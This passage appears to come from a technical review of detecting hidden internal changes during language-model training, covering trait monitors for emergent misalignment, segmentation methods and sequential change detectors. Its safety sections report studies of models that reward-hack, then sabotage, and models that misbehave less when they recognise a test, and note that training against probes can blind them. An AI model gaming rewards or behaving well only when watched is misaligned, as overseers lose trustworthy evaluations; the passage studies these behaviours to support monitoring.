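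Some intermediate results, called quiet features, became readable while the loss was still flat. On the addition task, the carries for the first few digits became readable before the loss fell. On the breadth-first search task, the later positions became readable first. Most of the evidence comes from comparing separate training runs with different budgets, but the researchers found the same pattern within single runs.

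They suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing. Getting some of the carries right doesn't help much until the model can combine them with everything else the answer needs. The ablations gave these results:

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
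| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue of points to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Removing the carry in 16-bit addition multiplies the loss by about 40 million, mainly because the loss was almost zero before. The loss after removal is 0.031, while guessing a bit would give a loss of 0.69, so the model still gets most of the output right. Removing the next bit of the first number makes the model worse than guessing in 32-bit addition but has no effect in 16-bit addition, even though a probe could read the bit there. Either the model didn't use the bit at that point or it had another copy.

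These tests ablated features in models that had already learned the tasks. They therefore show that the finished models relied on the features, but not that the features did anything while the loss was flat and there was little performance to lose. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues think the models may have switched to other representations, but they didn't investigate this. Someone who probed only the final models could have missed that those features ever formed.

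### Fixed directions during fine-tuning

Safety research often concerns a model's dispositions, such as its willingness to cause harm. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change these dispositions well beyond that task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice in unrelated conversations. This is called emergent misalignment. The training loss gives little sign of it because the loss only measures how well the model fits the new data.

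Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in 2025 with about the smallest change that LoRA allows. A rank-1 adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to

Wx + (a·x)b.

Only the vectors a and b are trained. The adapter can push the activations only along b, whatever the input, so researchers can follow one vector through training instead of searching billions of weights. They found that b turned sharply within a narrow window of training steps and that the model's behaviour went through a matching transition. This is some of the clearest evidence of a sudden internal change in a safety-relevant disposition. However, the setup forces the change into one direction, and larger adapters might spread it over many.

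Most monitors instead use directions chosen before training begins. For example, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) build a "persona vector" for a trait such as sycophancy from answers that display the trait and answers that suppress it, the same way researchers build a refusal direction. After fine-tuning, the model's shift along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait appeared in its answers. This supports using the vectors to measure traits, but it doesn't show when during training a trait changed, because the comparison covers only the models before and after.

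Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured seven traits throughout training: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find a direction for each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, paired each prompt with 30 questions, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. They computed these directions once, on the original model, and kept them fixed.

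During fine-tuning, the researchers ran the model on 115 neutral prompts every ten steps, averaged the activations and measured how far the average had moved along each of the seven directions. A separate statistical model for each language model converted these seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. They calibrated it on four datasets, for which they had measured the actual rate by having GPT-4o grade the language model's answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the rate was above 6%.

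The main test covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets not used in calibration. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 1.8% of these (about four) and falsely flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about five). The checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints within a run resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 468 independent checkpoints would. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at or before the checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the threshold, though an alarm at that same checkpoint gives no lead time.

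Reducing the seven numbers to one would have hidden some of the danger. A single combined direction, mostly lower harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the calibration data. Yet two runs of the same Llama model moved almost equally far along it, and one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. In Llama and Gemma, harmless training on school mathematics moved the model in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. A large movement is therefore a reason to test the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the model has become dangerous.

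The detection figures also don't show that misalignment arose suddenly, because a gradual rise would cross 6% at some checkpoint too. Kaplan's readings moved steadily as the harmful share of the training data grew, but that experiment compared runs with different shares, while Turner and colleagues followed the steps of a single run. The two results are compatible, since a larger harmful share could shift the final level even if every run reaches that level quickly.

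When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, the movement reached its full size by step 10, the first reading after training began. From then on, its size no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed, but its direction was still close to that of the LoRA runs in all the dangerous cases they tested.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a less reassuring result by Drake and Eberstadt. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, LoRA moved the activations towards a misaligned persona that the model already had, but full fine-tuning on the same data didn't. A monitor that read only that persona's direction could work well in LoRA experiments but miss the same problem after full fine-tuning. The studies used different models, data and directions, so they don't directly contradict each other.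 Nghiem and colleagues expect that their monitor may need recalibration when the model or training method changes.

### The onset of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can lead to a similar change without any harmful examples in the data. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program report that its tests passed. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied what else changes when a model learns to do this. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it on real coding environments the company had used.

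The model's scores on several misalignment evaluations rose sharply when it learned to hack. It began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, although training had rewarded none of these. The average reward would have been misleading, because a hacked task counts as a success. The reward therefore rises when hacking begins, and the run appears to be going well.

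Further safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat evaluations, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks. An average dominated by chats would have understated the misalignment. The misalignment appeared suddenly in the model's behaviour, but the evaluations don't show whether a matching internal change came earlier. The researchers had made hacking more likely by telling the model how to do it, so the timing may be different in a normal run.

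### When a model recognises the test

A safety score can improve because a model has become safer or because it has become better at noticing tests. Let r be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as tests, h₁ its rate of harmful answers on those prompts, and h₂ the rate on the rest. The measured rate is

r·h₁ + (1 − r)·h₂.

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If r, the share of tests it recognises, rises from 20% to 80%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8% to 2%. The model looks four times safer, but it still misbehaves with real users 10% of the time, assuming it doesn't mistake their requests for tests.

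Apollo Research and OpenAI ran into this problem in September 2025, when they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as withholding information or secretly breaking rules. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test, and their experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests, although they couldn't say how much.

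Written reasoning shows that a model has recognised a test only if the model mentions it, so Anthropic has also studied internal representations. Its researchers suppressed representations related to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month, and the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations. Like the ablation test for carries, this shows that the model used these representations rather than only containing them.

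A probe for recognition could in principle estimate r at every checkpoint and show whether it rose gradually or jumped. Suitable examples are hard to find because test prompts tend to differ from real requests in length, style and subject, and a probe fitted to the two groups might detect any of these instead of the model's suspicion. Matched pairs, such as the same request with and without signs of a test, would make that less likely. Like other probes, it would also need refitting and a new threshold after model updates.

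Nghiem and colleagues read activations on neutral prompts instead of grading answers, partly because a model may adjust its answers when it is being evaluated. This reduces the problem of deliberate good behaviour, but the neutral prompts could also look like a test. Developers should be wary of using any probe as a training target, because training against a probe can make it unreliable. For example, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe stopped flagging harmful text even though harmful and harmless text remained separable in the activations.

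## Locating changes in a finished run

The acceleration formula that Kangaslahti and colleagues used to date changes compares only three readings at a time, so noise in any one of them can move the date. Segmentation uses all the readings from a finished run. It divides them into consecutive stretches of similar readings, and the boundaries between stretches are the estimated change points.

### A cost per segment and a penalty per break

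A segmentation method needs a cost C that measures how badly a simple description fits a segment. The simplest description is a constant level, and its cost is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean. Extra breaks never raise this cost, and it reaches zero when every reading has its own segment. The analyst therefore charges a penalty β for each break and minimises

C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + β × (number of breaks).

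Suppose a head's score at eight checkpoints is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8. With no break, the total squared error around the mean is about 1.069. A break after the fourth checkpoint gives two segments with means of 0.125 and 0.85, which reduces the error by about 1.05, to 0.018. Further breaks reduce it by at most 0.005 each on average, so any penalty per break between 0.005 and 1.05 gives the same single change point.

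Real series are rarely so clear, and the number of breaks found in them can depend heavily on the penalty. If the noise is independent from reading to reading with variance σ², a common choice for n readings is 2σ² ln n, which is about 0.012 here. But readings from neighbouring checkpoints tend to drift together, which makes this penalty too low and leads to spurious breaks.

### Binary segmentation and PELT

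A series of n readings can be divided into consecutive segments in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. A run with 154 checkpoints has about 10⁴⁶ possible divisions, which is too many to try one by one.

Binary segmentation finds the single best break, keeps it if it reduces the error by more than the penalty, and then repeats the search within each part. This is fast, but it can miss breaks that justify the penalty only when added together. In the series 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, two breaks would reduce the squared error by 2.0, but the best single break reduces it by only 0.5. With a penalty of 0.8 per break, binary segmentation finds no breaks, even though the two together would reduce the error by more than their combined penalty of 1.6.

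PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) finds the true minimum cost. It works through the series and stores the lowest possible cost up to each reading, trying every earlier position as the last break. It saves work by dropping positions that can no longer lead to the lowest cost. In the head's series, with a penalty of 0.1, keeping the first five readings together gives a cost of 0.372. Breaking after the fourth gives 0.1075, and adding another break straight after the fifth would bring that to 0.2075. Whatever the later readings are, a segment that contains all of the first five will therefore have a higher cost than the same readings split at those two breaks, so PELT rules it out. Either method takes almost no time on a few hundred checkpoints, so there is little reason to use the approximate one.

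### Choosing the cost

Squared error around a constant level detects only changes in the mean. Suppose a reading alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 for four checkpoints, then between 0.3 and 0.7 for four more. The mean is 0.5 throughout, so adding a break in the middle does not reduce the squared error. If each segment is instead scored by n ln s², where s² is the variance of its n readings, the same break lowers the total by about 18. The variance needs a floor, because a segment of identical readings would otherwise score minus infinity.

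To find changes in slope, the analyst fits a straight line to each segment and adds up the squared distances from it. A kernel cost can detect changes in the whole distribution, such as a switch from readings around one level to readings split between two. It gives each pair of readings x and y a similarity, often exp(−γ(x − y)²), which is 1 for equal readings and close to 0 for distant ones. The number γ sets what counts as distant. The cost of a segment of n readings is

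n − (1/n) × (sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs, including each reading with itself).

This is zero when all the readings in the segment are equal and grows as they become more varied. A kernel cost needs more readings per segment than a cost for the mean, because a few values are not enough to estimate a distribution well.

The wrong cost can find breaks that aren't there. Under a constant-level model, a steady climb of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8 has a squared error of 0.42 without a break and 0.10 with a break in the middle. With a penalty of 0.1, the method therefore reports a change point halfway along a perfectly straight line. With a penalty of 0.03, it reports two. Fitting a line as well exposes the mistake:

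| Series | Error around one level | Error around one line | Error around two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump after the fourth reading | 1.069 | 0.254 | 0.018 |
| Steady climb | 0.420 | 0 | 0.100 |

An analyst who claims a sudden change should at least check whether two constant levels fit the data better than a straight line. A better fit rules out a steady trend, but not a gradual change that follows a steep S-curve, because two levels would also fit that curve better than a line would.

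### Hidden Markov models of training

A hidden Markov model can combine many metrics from many runs. It assumes that a run is in one of a few unseen states at each checkpoint, that each state has its own typical metric values, and that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. This method also penalises switching. In a model with two states that each persist with probability 0.99, a switch lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6 compared with staying, so the model switches only when the other state improves the fit to the following readings by more than that. Unlike a segmentation, it can recognise a return to an earlier state.

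In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues fitted such models to 14 statistics of the weights, including their average size, their spread and the singular values of the weight matrices. They did not use the loss as an input. They rescaled each statistic within each run to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted one model per task to all of that task's training runs.

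They held out a fifth of the runs and chose the number of states with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood. An extra state lowers the criterion only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its parameters. With 14 statistics and unrestricted covariances, each state has 119 parameters, plus its transition probabilities. The chosen number of states was between three and six in every experiment. Ordinary clustering, which ignores the order of the checkpoints, usually used all 16 clusters it was allowed.

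For grokking, Hu and colleagues trained the network for addition modulo 113 with 40 random seeds. Every run memorised its examples in the same state, but the runs then took different routes:

| Runs | Fall in weight norm on leaving the first state (standard deviations) | Mean epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.68 | 1,810 |
| 34 | 0.59 | 2,950 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 5,450 |

They conclude that a "just-right" fall in the norm goes with the fastest generalisation, though only two runs support the fast route. The share of time spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in when a run generalised. Some of that relationship is automatic, because a run that generalises late must spend longer in the earlier states. When they restored layer normalisation and used smaller batches, the network learned about 30 times faster and all the runs followed the same route.

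A boundary between states doesn't show that anything changed suddenly. Hu and colleagues describe the training of their image classifier as smooth, yet their state model divided it into five states, and the weight norms grew at every transition. This looks like the result of fitting a steady increase with a model that assumes a constant level within each state, which splits the increase into steps.

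Hu and colleagues' language-model experiment is closer to the problem of hidden changes. It used five runs of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The average weight at first moved in one direction in two runs and in the opposite direction in the other three, before settling at about the same value in all five. The pretraining loss fell at roughly the same rate in every run, so it didn't reveal the split. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the split affected behaviour. Their data are also limited, because each run has only 28 intermediate checkpoints, as van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note in *PolyPythias*. That gives about 2,000 measured values for a five-state model that could have about 600 parameters.

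In a later worked example, *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2025) fitted a hidden Markov model to the weight statistics of a single grokking run. The fitted model had three states that roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence. The researchers chose this task because its transition is dramatic, and say that a method that failed here would probably miss subtler changes. Passing this test doesn't show that the method can detect those subtler changes. The statistics cover all the weight matrices, so they could hide a change in a few attention heads, just as the loss does.

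### Two methods, two sets of dates

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) applied two change-point methods to the same curves and got very different estimates of when the changes occurred in training. They trained a 12-layer model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and tested it on the 67 categories of BLiMP, each with 1,000 sentence pairs. At each checkpoint, they summed the model's perplexities over the grammatical sentences and over the ungrammatical ones, then subtracted the logarithm of the second sum from the logarithm of the first. A negative difference means the model favours the grammatical sentences.

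The categories were sorted by their average gap over the first 30% of checkpoints and over the last 30%. No category went from right to wrong.

| Preference, early and late | Categories | Average date, CUSUM (step) | Average date, ruptures (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early, right late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early, wrong late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

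One method, called CUSUM, subtracts the average gap before each candidate checkpoint from the average gap after it and picks the checkpoint where the difference is largest. (CUSUM usually refers to a running sum for monitoring live systems.) The other uses ruptures, a Python library for segmentation, with a kernel cost.

For the nine categories the model learned late, the average dates from CUSUM and ruptures are more than 13,000 steps apart. The dates for a single category can differ more. CUSUM dates the change in one category of noun ellipsis to step 30,000, while ruptures dates it to step 8,200. For a category about questions that begin with words such as "who", CUSUM gives step 350 and ruptures gives step 9,750.

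In the steady climb from 0.1 to 0.8, the average after any point exceeds the average before it by exactly 0.4, so noise determines the CUSUM date. The difference is noisiest near the ends, where one of the averages covers only a few readings. Standard mean-shift segmentation corrects for this by multiplying the squared difference by t(T − t)/T, where t is the number of readings before the break and T is the total. For the head's series, this gives 2 × 0.725², or about 1.05, which equals the reduction in squared error.

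Manna and colleagues left out this weighting, although they excluded a few checkpoints at each end. Of the dates for the 24 categories the model kept getting wrong, 15 are step 350 or step 1,250, and five are step 13,000 or later. The average date, step 5,542, is more than 2,000 steps from any of the 24 dates.

The dates from the ruptures library aren't much better. They all fall on five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750 of a 30,800-step run. This may be because the library, by default, considers only every fifth reading as a possible break. The five checkpoints average step 6,630, and the average for each of the three classes is within 400 steps of that, so choosing arbitrarily among the five could have produced much the same table.

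Manna and colleagues preferred CUSUM because it separated the classes more clearly. But they had defined the classes from the same curves, so the separation is not independent evidence that the dates are right. They conclude that the model organised its grammar in a critical phase that culminated around steps 5,000 to 7,000. Their best evidence is that the sizes of the attention weight matrices began to differ between layers around steps 4,000 to 6,000. However, they studied only one run, and its listed warm-up of 32,000 steps is longer than the run itself, so the learning rate was apparently still rising throughout. The classification is better supported than the dates. The model developed a preference for the ungrammatical sentences in about a third of the categories, which a single BLiMP average would not reveal.

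### A jump between two checkpoints

No method can date a change more precisely than the spacing of the checkpoints allows. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured how the activations for 96 long documents change from layer to layer. For each document at each layer, they calculated how far its average activation lies from that of the other documents, relative to the variation within the document. They also calculated the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary, which is k if the variation is spread equally over k directions. When these two numbers are plotted against each other, the deeper layers of eight finished models all end up in one small region, while most untrained networks drift away from it.

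They then measured 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer readings inside the region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. Their "inertia coefficient" measures how much of the movement from one layer to the next carries over to the following layer. It fell from about 0.5 to nearly zero in the same interval. A third quantity, which measures whether the documents' paths converge, turned positive but did not jump.

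The public release contains no checkpoint between these two steps. The change may have happened within a few updates or built up gradually over all 256, during which the model read more than 500 million tokens. The interval is a tiny part of a 143,000-step run, but it is as long as all the training before it. Song and colleagues call the change a phase transition, but the measurements support only a large change within this interval, not a discontinuous one. The two jumps also aren't independent confirmations, since both come from the same paths through the layers.

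At step 0, before any training, 89% of the deep-layer readings already lay inside the region. Song and colleagues don't count this as the trained state, because the inertia coefficient was still high and the readings were still moving steadily in one direction. They happened to be passing through the region at the last layer. A monitor that tracked only the share of readings inside the region would have wrongly indicated the trained state at step 0.

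### Linear and logarithmic time

A logarithmic axis makes late changes look steeper because it multiplies the slope of a curve at step t by t, up to a constant factor. A linear axis can make early changes look sharper than they are. On a linear axis that covers the whole Pythia run, steps 256 to 512 take up 0.18% of the width, so any change between them looks vertical. On a logarithmic axis from step 64 to the end, they take up 9%.

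Changing the plot doesn't remove the problem, because the choice of checkpoints also determines how the readings are spaced. A constant-level segmentation uses only the order of the readings, so it treats steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 as equally spaced. Suppose a quantity grows in proportion to the number of steps and reaches 1 at step 128. With checkpoints at 1, 2, 4 and so on, half of the increase falls between the last two. The best single break comes between steps 32 and 64 and cuts the squared error from 0.84 to 0.17, even though the growth was steady.

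Comparing neighbouring checkpoints raises the same difficulty. van der Wal and colleagues tracked how far linguistic representations moved from one checkpoint to the next in 50 runs of small Pythia models. The movement grew until about step 1,000, then stayed level until about step 10,000. Pythia's checkpoints come at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. The gaps between checkpoints therefore also grow until about step 1,000, which may explain some of the early increase in movement. Dividing each change by the number of steps between checkpoints helps to check for this, but it understates the speed of a representation that moves back and forth.

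### Choosing denser checkpoints

Pythia's checkpoints are most widely spaced, relative to the training already done, where much of the interesting change happens. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work that found various circuits, including induction heads, forming between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Pythia has five checkpoints in that range. If each checkpoint's step number were 10% higher than the last, there would be about 17 in that range, and about 100 would cover steps 10 to 143,000, fewer than the 154 Pythia has. But gaps near the end would grow from 1,000 steps to as many as about 13,000.

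The loss is a poor guide to when to save checkpoints. Manna and colleagues saved most often, every 50 steps, during the first 1,000 steps because the loss falls fastest there, but the phase they consider critical came thousands of steps later. An easily computed internal measurement, such as the attention scores of every head, is a better guide, and logging it every few steps takes far less storage than saving the weights.

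If a jump falls between two checkpoints, the developer can repeat that part of the run and save more often. This requires the saved weights, the optimiser's internal state and the same data order. The repeated run should nearly reproduce the original measurements at the next original checkpoint. For a change as early as the one in Pythia-1.4B, restarting from the beginning is simpler. Training to step 512 takes less than 0.4% of the original computation, and saving a checkpoint every eight steps would add 31 readings inside the gap.

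## Raising an alarm while the system runs

Repeating a stretch of training with denser checkpoints helps only once someone knows which stretch to repeat. During the run, the analyst has to judge each new reading without the later readings that segmentation uses. An early rule from factory quality control raises an alarm whenever a single reading falls outside preset limits. This rule ignores all earlier readings, so it can take a very long time to detect a small change (Halme and Koivunen, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026).

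### Adding up small excesses

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence forward from one reading to the next. The analyst first converts each reading to z(t), the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the normal level. The monitor then computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k),

starting from zero, and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Here are ten readings with k = 0.5 and h = 4. The true level rises by one standard deviation from the sixth reading on.

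| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The third reading raises the sum to 0.6, and the fourth returns it to zero. Every reading from the sixth on exceeds k, and the alarm comes at the tenth, the fifth reading since the change. No reading reaches 2, so a rule that requires a reading above 3 would not yet have detected the change. Without the reset to zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative sum that a later change would first have to cancel. To detect decreases as well, the analyst runs a second sum on −z.

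Analysts usually set k to half the smallest shift they want to detect quickly, as Franck, Driscoll and colleagues explain in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2026). With k = 0.5, unchanged readings lower the sum by 0.5 on average, and readings shifted by one standard deviation raise it by 0.5 on average. A shift of only 0.4 standard deviations would still lower the sum by an average of 0.1 per reading, so the alarm could take a very long time.

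The threshold h controls how often the monitor raises a false alarm. For independent, normally distributed readings, h = 4 gives a false alarm about every 340 readings and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 8. Raising h to 5 increases these figures to about 930 and 10. A rule that alarms on any single reading above 3 gives a false alarm about every 740 readings but needs 44 to detect the same shift.

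### Run length and delay

The average run length to a false alarm is the expected number of readings before the monitor alarms when nothing has changed. Because this is an average, a false alarm can come much sooner. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, note that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed for the rules they study. Under this approximation, a monitor with an average run length of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of a false alarm within its first 1,000 readings.

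An analyst could instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), this often lengthens the detection delay.

How quickly any monitor can detect a change depends on how different the readings are before and after it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures this difference. It is the average, over readings after the change, of the logarithm of how much more probable each reading is under the new distribution than under the old one. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. If the average run length has to be at least γ, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

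ln γ / D.

Each reading after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and the monitor must accumulate about ln γ units before it can safely alarm. With γ = 10,000 and a shift of one standard deviation, the delay is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 readings. Making the run length ten times longer adds fewer than 5 readings, while halving the shift quadruples the delay. Choosing a measurement that separates the two states well therefore shortens the delay much more than tolerating more false alarms does.

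The formula is exact only in the limit of very long run lengths. At γ = 10,000, a CUSUM takes about 15 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, slightly fewer than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out terms that stop mattering as γ grows. Halme and Koivunen also give a safe rule for setting the threshold. If the monitor adds up the logarithms of the probability ratios, a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. For γ = 10,000 and a shift of one standard deviation, the rule gives h = 9.2. The smallest sufficient threshold is about 7.35, so following the rule adds about four readings of delay.

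### One head in a hundred, or all of them

Suppose a monitor reads 100 attention heads at every step. The readings are independent and normally distributed, and the analyst will accept one false alarm per 10,000 steps. The analyst can run one CUSUM on the average of the heads or a separate CUSUM on each head. Separate CUSUMs create a hundred chances of a false alarm, so each one needs an average run length of a million steps.

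The average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If one head shifts by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.01, which is a tenth of the average's standard deviation. The divergence is 0.005, so the formula gives 9.21/0.005, or about 1,840 steps. For the head's own CUSUM, the divergence is 0.5, and the formula gives 13.8/0.5, or about 28 steps.

The result reverses if all the heads shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, because the average then moves by one of its own standard deviations while each separate CUSUM has to detect a tiny shift. The last column of the table adds the terms that the formula leaves out, assuming that every CUSUM is set for the shift it has to detect.

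| Change | Monitor | Delay from the formula | Approximate actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head shifts by 1 | Average | 1,840 | 600 |
| One head shifts by 1 | Separate alarms | 28 | 24 |
| All heads shift by 0.1 | Average | 18 | 15 |
| All heads shift by 0.1 | Separate alarms | 2,760 | 500 |

The formula greatly overstates the two long delays. The terms it omits matter most for small shifts, and it also ignores that the first of 100 alarms comes much sooner than a typical one. Even so, the wrong monitor takes at least 25 times as long as the right one. Pythia has only 154 checkpoints, so a monitor that needs 500 readings would most likely never raise an alarm.

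### Statistics for few, some or all

The simplest solution is to run both monitors and allow each one half of the false alarms. Each run length then has to double, which adds ln 2/0.5, or about 1.4 steps, to the short delays. This works when one head changes or all of them do, but it works poorly for numbers in between. If ten heads each shift by 0.32, the formula gives a delay of about 184 steps for the average and 276 for separate alarms, compared with 18 for an analyst who knew which ten heads to add up.

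Xie and Siegmund developed a statistic for this intermediate case. They take the strength of the evidence in each stream, ℓ, and convert it to

log(1 − p₀ + p₀e^ℓ),

where p₀ is a guess at the fraction of streams that will change. Then they add up the results. With p₀ = 0.1, weak evidence of 0.5 shrinks to 0.06, while strong evidence of 8 only drops to 5.7. The unaffected streams therefore contribute little noise to the total. The table gives their simulated delays for 100 streams, with an average run length of about 5,000 and shifts of one standard deviation.

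| Streams that shift | Strongest stream only | Sum of separate CUSUMs | Sum of evidence, p₀ = 1 | Sum of evidence, p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The version with p₀ = 0.1 is never far from the best. Xie and Siegmund also ran two versions side by side, one with a small p₀ and one with a large p₀. With 400 streams and a change in only one, this reduced the delay from 23.3 to 17.8 steps.

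The sum of separate CUSUMs detects changes more slowly in these simulations, but it doesn't assume that all the streams change at the same moment. That could make it the better choice for a training run in which related heads develop at different steps. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found that, with ten sensors, watching the largest CUSUM was faster when one or two sensors changed, and the sum was faster when three or more did.

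Detection also requires more evidence when the size of each stream's shift is unknown. Halme and Koivunen cite a worst-case result in which the required evidence grows from ln γ to about ln γ + (K/2) ln ln γ for K streams. With 100 streams and γ = 10,000, the second term is about 111, compared with 9.2 for the first. Estimators designed for changes in a few streams, or for small changes in many, can avoid some of this increase. Halme and Koivunen suggest running one of each kind in parallel, and consider how best to combine them an open problem.

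### Bayesian detectors

A Bayesian detector calculates the probability that the change has already happened. The analyst has to supply ρ, the chance of a change at each step. If the probability was p after the last reading, it rises to q = p + (1 − p)ρ before the next one arrives. The new reading then updates it to

qL / (qL + 1 − q),

where L is how many times more probable the reading is after a change than before it.

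For the ten readings above, with ρ = 0.01 and a shift of one standard deviation, the probability is 2% after the fifth reading, 31% after the eighth and 74% after the tenth. Raising an alarm only when the probability reaches 1 − α keeps the chance of a false alarm below α, so a detector with a 5% limit needs a probability of 95% and would not have raised an alarm by the tenth reading. That guarantee depends on ρ being right, and few developers could say how often a model's internal workings reorganise.

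The detector can still be useful when ρ is a guess, because the analyst can set its threshold by average run length instead. Halme and Koivunen compared detectors this way in a simulation, with a shift of half a standard deviation and an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, which occurs when the change comes at the start. The Bayesian detectors were faster for many later changes. Other Bayesian methods keep a separate probability for every possible time since the last change, so they can continue detecting changes after the first.

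### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM and the Bayesian detector both require at least rough knowledge of how readings are distributed, while a betting-based test requires much less. In this test, a hypothetical bettor stakes money on each new reading, under rules that make it impossible to profit on average as long as nothing has changed. If the bettor makes a large profit anyway, something has probably changed.

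Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a version in which the bettor adds one unit of money before every reading. The wealth M then develops as

M(t) = (1 + M(t − 1))(1 + λr(t)),

where r(t) is the return on the bet and λ its size. The monitor alarms when M reaches 1/α. Its average run length is then at least 1/α, for a simple reason. After t steps, the bettor has put in t units. In a game that is at best fair, the expected wealth at the alarm can't exceed the expected amount put in, which equals the expected number of steps. Since the wealth at the alarm is at least 1/α, so is the expected number of steps.

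Suppose a model normally gives a flagged answer 10% of the time. Let r be 0.9 for a flagged answer and −0.1 for any other, so that the average return is zero. With a bet size of λ = 1, a flagged answer multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and any other by 0.9. If the flagged share rises to 50%, the wealth reaches 10,000 after about 34 answers, or about 18 with λ = 4.44. If the share rises only to 20%, λ = 1 needs around 210 answers, while with λ = 4.44 the wealth tends to shrink, even though each bet is profitable on average. One flagged answer multiplies the wealth by 5, but the four other answers that typically come with it each multiply it by 0.56, which leaves less than half. Choosing λ therefore involves the same tradeoff as choosing k in CUSUM.

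*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops the general framework. Its guarantees hold at finite run lengths and don't require a particular family of distributions. The bettor can change the bet at any time, as long as each bet uses only past readings. This flexibility suits an analyst who doesn't know in advance what will change. But the analyst needs to know the average return before the change, and in practice has to estimate it.

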